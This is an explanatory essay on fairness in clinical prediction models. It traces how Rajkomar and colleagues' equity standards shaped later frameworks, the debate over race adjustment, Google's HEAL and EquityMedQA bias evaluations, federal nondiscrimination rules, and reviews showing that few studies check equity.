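Rajkomar and colleagues say that principles of distributive justice inspired their three standards, but they cite no work of political philosophy. The goal of all three standards is equality between groups, or a smaller gap. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, classify equality measures like these as egalitarian and describe several alternatives. A follower of John Rawls might choose the policy that does most for the worst-off group. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged people, and sufficientarians want everyone to reach an adequate minimum.

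These theories can recommend very different decisions. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give the example of ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive when only 40 units are available. If everyone received an equal share of four units, all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people would save those eight.

Hertweck and colleagues also argue that equality between groups is not itself a theory of distributive justice. Such theories usually specify what each individual should receive. Real systems fall short of that, and group fairness measures are used to check whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. Equal sensitivity, for instance, makes sense only if every patient with the condition ought to get an alert, which has to be justified separately.

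Equal outcomes comes closest to a principle of justice, because it concerns health itself. Its strong form also rules out levelling down, since both groups have to benefit. But it can't settle some important choices. Suppose that without a model, 80 of every 1,000 Black patients and 60 of every 1,000 white patients die. One model would reduce the deaths to 68 and 50, and another would reduce them to 55 and 30. Only the first meets the strong form, because it narrows the gap from 20 deaths to 18. The second would save more patients in both groups and would be the better choice under Rawls's rule. Rajkomar and colleagues give no method for weighing a smaller gap against more lives saved. Their standards are useful measurements, with outcomes ranked first, but they don't amount to a theory.

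### Whether a model should use race

Developers sometimes hope to avoid these choices by leaving group membership out of the model's features, an approach called "unawareness". Rajkomar and colleagues deliberately don't recommend it. A complex model can often infer what its developers left out. They cite a study, co-written by Corrado, in which a model identified patients' sex from images of the retina, something ophthalmologists can't do. Wilms and Heitz later gave an example of a training method that applied different thresholds to different groups without access to group membership. Removing features may also make predictions worse for everyone. And a hospital that doesn't record group membership can't compare error rates between groups, even if its model doesn't use the information.

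Doctors soon began to argue for removing race from older clinical formulas. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) collected examples of "race correction". One equation for kidney function multiplied the result by 1.21 for Black patients, so a reading of 50 became 60.5. Because a higher result indicates healthier kidneys, this could delay a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list. A heart-failure score added three points for patients who were not Black, which made Black patients look less likely to die and could steer care away from them. A calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women. Its developers had found that marital status and insurance also predicted success but left them out.

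Vyas and colleagues asked clinicians to judge whether each race correction was likely to relieve inequities or make them worse, but didn't ask for race to be removed from every formula. This is compatible with the view of Rajkomar and colleagues, who reject removal as a general rule but don't claim that race belongs in every model. Medical practice has since moved toward removal. A race-free equation has largely replaced the old kidney formulas, and a doctor writing in Undark (*Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, 2026) welcomed new heart-disease guidelines that no longer require a patient's race.

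Removing race and ethnicity from a model has mixed effects. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) used the records of 4,230 patients who had surgery at Kaiser Permanente Southern California. They built models with and without race and ethnicity to predict whether the cancer would return within three years, and flagged patients whose predicted risk was above 5%.

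| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False-positive rate, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False-positive rate, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

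Khor and colleagues concluded that including race made the model fairer on several measures. Its risk estimates for Black patients became more accurate, and the gap in positive predictive value between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 7.1 to 4.9 percentage points. But the gap in false-positive rates rose from 5.6 to 17.8 points. The model missed almost the same share of all recurrences without race (7.2%) as with it (7.3%). Judging from the recurrence rates, the model with race missed recurrences in roughly ten more white patients and ten fewer patients from the other groups, of whom only about one was Black. Including race worked much like lowering the threshold for minority patients and raising it for white patients.

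Khor's team also calculated each group's net benefit, a score that counts the recurrences found and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. Including race increased net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients but slightly reduced it for white patients and for Black patients, whose score fell from 72.5% to 70.9% of the maximum possible.

Race can also help a model account for poor data. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults, mostly from community health centers in the southern United States. A recorded family history of colorectal cancer raised the odds of the disease by 74% for white participants but made no measurable difference for Black participants, probably in part because their family histories were less complete. A model without race treated a blank family history as equal evidence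 of lower risk for everyone and underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race increased the proportion of Black participants in the half predicted to be at higher risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, but hardly improved the model's overall ability to rank people by risk.

If race stands in for another factor, developers can try to measure that factor directly. Were, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*, cite a model that predicted deaths in hospital more accurately for Black patients once it included factors such as income, education and location. They would include race only when it makes a model fairer and the developers understand what race represents in it.

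For many decisions, the choice of whether to use race affects few patients. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) compared predictions with and without race for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, assuming that the versions with race were accurate. Removing race distorted the risk estimates considerably, but at least 95% of people would have received the same recommendation. Most of the others were close to the threshold, where treatment has little net benefit. Using race added the equivalent of at most two successfully treated patients per 10,000 people overall. The choice mattered more when treatment was scarce. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could get statins, using race would add a net benefit of about 80 per 10,000 for Black patients.

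## What hospitals, regulators and Google did with the ideas, 2019 to 2026

### Six stages of checks

No single standard of fairness suits every model, so Rajkomar and colleagues want the people who build and use a model to choose a standard early and keep checking it. Their recommendations cover six stages.

| Stage | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| Design | Agree on the model's goal with a wide range of people, including members of protected groups. Decide which groups to protect. Check whether past disparities have distorted the label. |
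| Data collection | Document the training data. Record who belongs to a protected group, weighing this against privacy. Check that the data include enough patients and features for each group. |
| Training | Train the model with the fairness goals in mind. |
| Evaluation | Measure performance and allocation for each group. Compare the training data with the data the model will meet in use. Find out whether clinicians find the predictions useful, at first without affecting patients. |
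| Launch review | Decide whether to launch, together with representatives of the protected group. |
| Monitored deployment | Introduce the model gradually, track its results with automated alerts, and ask clinicians and patients for feedback. Consider a formal trial. |

The order matters because some harms show up at only one stage. A label distorted by past underdiagnosis will pass the evaluation, so the team has to catch it during design. Dismissal bias appears only after launch, because nurses can't ignore alerts that are hidden from them during a trial run.

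Small hospitals will struggle with the evaluation stage because they have so few cases. If 50 Black patients deteriorate in a year and the model catches 32 of them, its measured sensitivity is 64%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. The hospital might need several years of data to tell a serious gap from chance.

The recommendations are also written for hospitals that build their own models or have a close partner build them. A hospital that buys a finished score, as many did with the care-management score that Obermeyer's team studied, has no control over the first three stages and may not know what label the developers used. The table doesn't give a standard that a model must meet to pass. Representatives of the protected group take part in the launch review, but Rajkomar and colleagues don't say what should happen if those representatives object.

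### Chin's later work

The 2018 article's clearest influence came through Marshall Chin. He was part of a mainly University of Chicago team, Rojas, Fahrenbach and colleagues, that turned the article's three standards into a working procedure in *Framework for Integrating Equity Into Machine Learning Models* (*Chest*, 2022). The 2018 article's acknowledgments thank two other members of the team, John Fahrenbach and James Williams, for testing its ideas on real prediction tasks.

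Their example is a hypothetical health system that predicts which hospital patients will die within six months and directs palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness, to those at highest risk. The team compares the model's performance, patients' outcomes and who receives palliative care between socially advantaged and disadvantaged groups. If it finds a gap, it looks for the root cause, such as biased data or the way staff interpret the scores, and brainstorms solutions.

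The search for causes partly answers the Stanford editorial's objection that a difference between groups doesn't show whether anything unfair has happened. But the framework has no formal method for telling causes apart, and brainstorming is a weak substitute when the possible causes include decades of unequal treatment.

The palliative care example also has a label problem, because the risk of dying within six months is an imperfect measure of who needs help. A patient in severe pain who will live for two more years has a low risk, and so gets low priority. If one group has more long, painful illnesses than another, its members could miss out on care they need even though the model predicts death equally well for both groups. Comparing patients' outcomes might reveal this, but comparing error rates would not. The example is hypothetical, so it can't show whether the procedure narrows gaps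 in practice.

Chin then took the ideas to a national panel. In 2020 a letter from Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal research agency, how clinical algorithms contribute to racial and ethnic bias. The agency commissioned a review of the evidence and, with the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities, convened an expert panel that Chin co-chaired. Its conclusions appeared in December 2023, when Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, set out five principles:

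- promote equity throughout an algorithm's life;
- make algorithms and their use transparent and explainable;
- involve patients and communities, and earn their trust;
- identify fairness problems and trade-offs explicitly;
- hold people and organizations accountable for the results.

The fourth principle draws directly on the 2018 article. The panel recommends judging algorithms by distributive justice and measuring clinical outcomes, resource allocation and performance, citing both the 2018 article and the *Chest* framework. Its discussion of the principle cites the 2018 article in four places and repeats the article's remark that there is no "cookie-cutter" solution.

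Other recommendations go further than the article. The panel wants hospitals to tell patients when an algorithm plays a part in their care and how well it works for people like them. It calls for hospitals to switch off unfair algorithms that have harmed people, and for those people to get redress. It also says hospitals with little technical capacity should get help with testing. If several of them pooled their data for this, it would ease the problem of small numbers.

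Chin and colleagues give no rule in their principles for choosing between conflicting standards of fairness. They first define an unbiased algorithm as one for which patients with equal scores have equal needs, which is the test Obermeyer's team applied to the care-management score. Later they recommend measuring equalized odds and equal allocation as well, though they acknowledge that such definitions are mathematically incompatible. They also had little evidence to draw on, because the commissioned review had mainly shown how little researchers knew. Federal agencies convened the panel and some of their staff were coauthors, but the article carries a disclaimer that it isn't official policy.

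The article's influence on other frameworks is harder to trace. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that helps health care organizations avoid AI tools that would worsen inequities. Its team was based largely at Duke University and included a community representative but none of the 2018 authors. A similar aim or sequence of stages is poor evidence of influence, since even Chin's panel took its five-phase life cycle from work by the National Academy of Medicine rather than from the 2018 table.

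### Google's later tests

Greg Corrado is an author of two later Google projects on health equity. One of them, HEAL, departs from the standard of equal performance. It estimates how likely a tool is to work better for groups whose health is worse on average (Schaekermann and Horn, 2024), so a tool that was equally accurate for everyone would not be ideal on this measure.

This is close to the "affirmative algorithms" that Grote and Keeling defended. Geoff Keeling also co-wrote the full paper, *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)* (2024), in which Schaekermann, Spitz and colleagues present the measure as a complement to existing ones and test it on a model for skin conditions.

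According to a later review, *Economic, ethical, and regulatory dimensions of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, the skin model scored 92.1% when the team compared the sexes, but 0.0% for older adults with conditions other than cancer. The first figure means that the model very probably worked better for the sex with worse health outcomes, not that it was right about 92.1% of women. The second means that there was practically no sign that it worked better for these older patients.

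HEAL therefore measures which group a tool serves best, but not how well it serves any group. A model that was right for 60% of a disadvantaged group and 55% of everyone else would meet its threshold, while one that was right for 90% and 92% would not, even though most patients in either group would prefer the second model.

The other project deals with chatbots, which were not yet a focus in 2018. Large language models answer medical questions in free text, so there is often no alert to count and no threshold to adjust. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had people read the answers instead. They released EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions, 4,619 in all, designed to provoke biased answers. Some questions contain a prejudiced assumption that the model ought to challenge. Others come in pairs that differ only in a detail such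 as the patient's race, sex or location. A language model wrote most of the questions, including 3,558 in the largest set. The team used 661 of those.

Raters looked for six kinds of bias:

- information that is inaccurate for some groups;
- answers that leave out some groups' experiences;
- stereotypes;
- accounts of health gaps that ignore causes outside a patient's control;
- failure to correct a prejudiced question;
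- answers that could deprive some groups of care or information.

The last of these resembles "allocation discrepancy" in the 2018 paper's glossary. For instance, a model might give one group of people a full answer about malaria symptoms and another group a poor answer or none.

The team tested Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model Google introduced in 2023, and collected 17,099 ratings. Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of its answers to the EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0% of its answers to common health questions. The EquityMedQA questions drew out more bias, as intended, so the higher figure isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users would get a biased answer.

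On a mixture of 240 ordinary and provocative questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and equity experts in 22.0%, but on EquityMedQA as a whole the two groups' rates were similar, with physicians slightly higher at 14.1%. A hospital that asked only its own doctors to review a chatbot could miss problems that other people would see, which supports the 2018 paper's advice to involve a wider range of people.

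The equity experts also compared pairs of answers to common health questions. They judged Med-PaLM 2's answer less biased than its predecessor's 19.3% of the time and more biased 2.0% of the time, and saw no difference in the rest. Both groups of raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to physicians' answers more often than the reverse.

Corrado is the only direct link between this project and the 2018 article, which is not among the project's 76 references. The project shows his public position six years later, though as one of 30 authors. Pfohl and colleagues write that their approach is "not sufficient to holistically assess" whether using an AI system leads to equitable health outcomes. In 2018 Corrado and his co-authors had called equal outcomes the most critical part of fairness. By 2024 Google had developed more ways to test a model's answers, but these tests still did not measure patients'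 health.

### Federal rules

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services published a nondiscrimination rule for health programs that receive federal money. Section 92.210 bars these programs from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers simple formulas as well as AI. Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. A court later vacated parts of the wider rule, but a June 2026 notice left the remaining provisions in force.

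A hospital's duty to identify a tool depends on the tool's inputs, but some of the worst problems come from labels. The developers of the care-management score left race out, so a hospital that searched its software for uses of race would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would first have to notice the harm. The rule also doesn't prescribe a measure of fairness, so a hospital still has to choose between standards.

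A separate federal rule addressed the problem of hospitals buying models without being able to see how the vendor built them. It required developers of certified health record software to supply a "model card" for their predictive tools, with information about the training data and how they had tested for fairness. Chin's panel had supported this kind of disclosure and cited the rule when it was still a proposal. Regulators later proposed to remove the requirement. Without it, a hospital would have to persuade the vendor to share the information or do its own testing.

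### How often anyone checks

Hospitals seem to have been slow to make fairness part of their routine work. *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024), an interview study, found that the centers gave equity limited attention as they set up oversight of their predictive tools. Academic centers usually have more specialists and data than other hospitals, so smaller hospitals may well do less. Chin's panel, citing a national survey of large health systems, described formal oversight of algorithms as rare. Neither source gives the share of hospitals that test their models for bias.

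Research on fairness has grown much faster, but it has concentrated on what is easiest to measure. In *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (2025), Liu, Ning and colleagues found 467 studies. Of the 435 that compared groups, 346 compared performance, such as sensitivity, and 134 tested whether the model flagged groups at equal rates. Only 14 checked whether predicted risks matched outcomes in each group.

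All 467 studies used retrospective data, and two-thirds used only public datasets. That makes it hard to learn whether a model improved anyone's health. Few studies were about fair distribution, and most of those concerned how institutions share data and computing work, not how hospitals allocate scarce care. Clinicians took an active part in only 33 studies.

Adjusting thresholds, a remedy the 2018 article discusses throughout, was also uncommon. Of the 267 studies that tried to reduce bias, 19 set different thresholds for different groups. Most changed how the model learned, which may suit computer scientists but isn't much use to a hospital that has bought a finished model and can change little except the threshold.

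Liu and colleagues included only papers about fairness, so their review can't show how often the developers of ordinary medical models think about it. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, provide a better test, in the field the Chicago team had used as its example. They reviewed 121 studies published from 2015 to 2026 and recorded whether each had reported performance by group, used a formal measure of fairness or tried to reduce bias. Eight had, another eight touched on the subject, and 105 did not address it.

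Sorting the studies by how close their models had come to patients gives a more detailed picture:

| How far the model had got | Studies | Equity addressed | Partly addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested only on the developers' own data | 80 | 0 | 5 | 75 |
| Tested on outside data or at several sites | 20 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Used or tested in live care | 21 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

None of the 80 early-stage studies fully addressed equity, although the 2018 article says this work should begin during design and training. Developers can still change the label or collect more data then. Some researchers may have planned to check later, and many early models never reach a patient. The last row is more worrying because 15 of the 21 studies reported nothing about equity, even though their models had already reached patient care.

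The better studies show that the checks are feasible. Colacci and colleagues compared sensitivity and specificity by age, sex, homelessness, and the wealth and racial makeup of patients' neighborhoods. Frechman and colleagues reported equalized odds by sex, race, ethnicity and age. In two of the studies in the "partly addressed" column, researchers relied on "unawareness", which meant leaving race out of the model, and discussed equity without measuring performance for any group.

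These counts cover only what researchers published, and a hospital may have tested a model for bias without writing about it. But readers of the other 105 studies, including hospitals thinking of adopting one of the models, can't tell whether the models work equally well for all patients.
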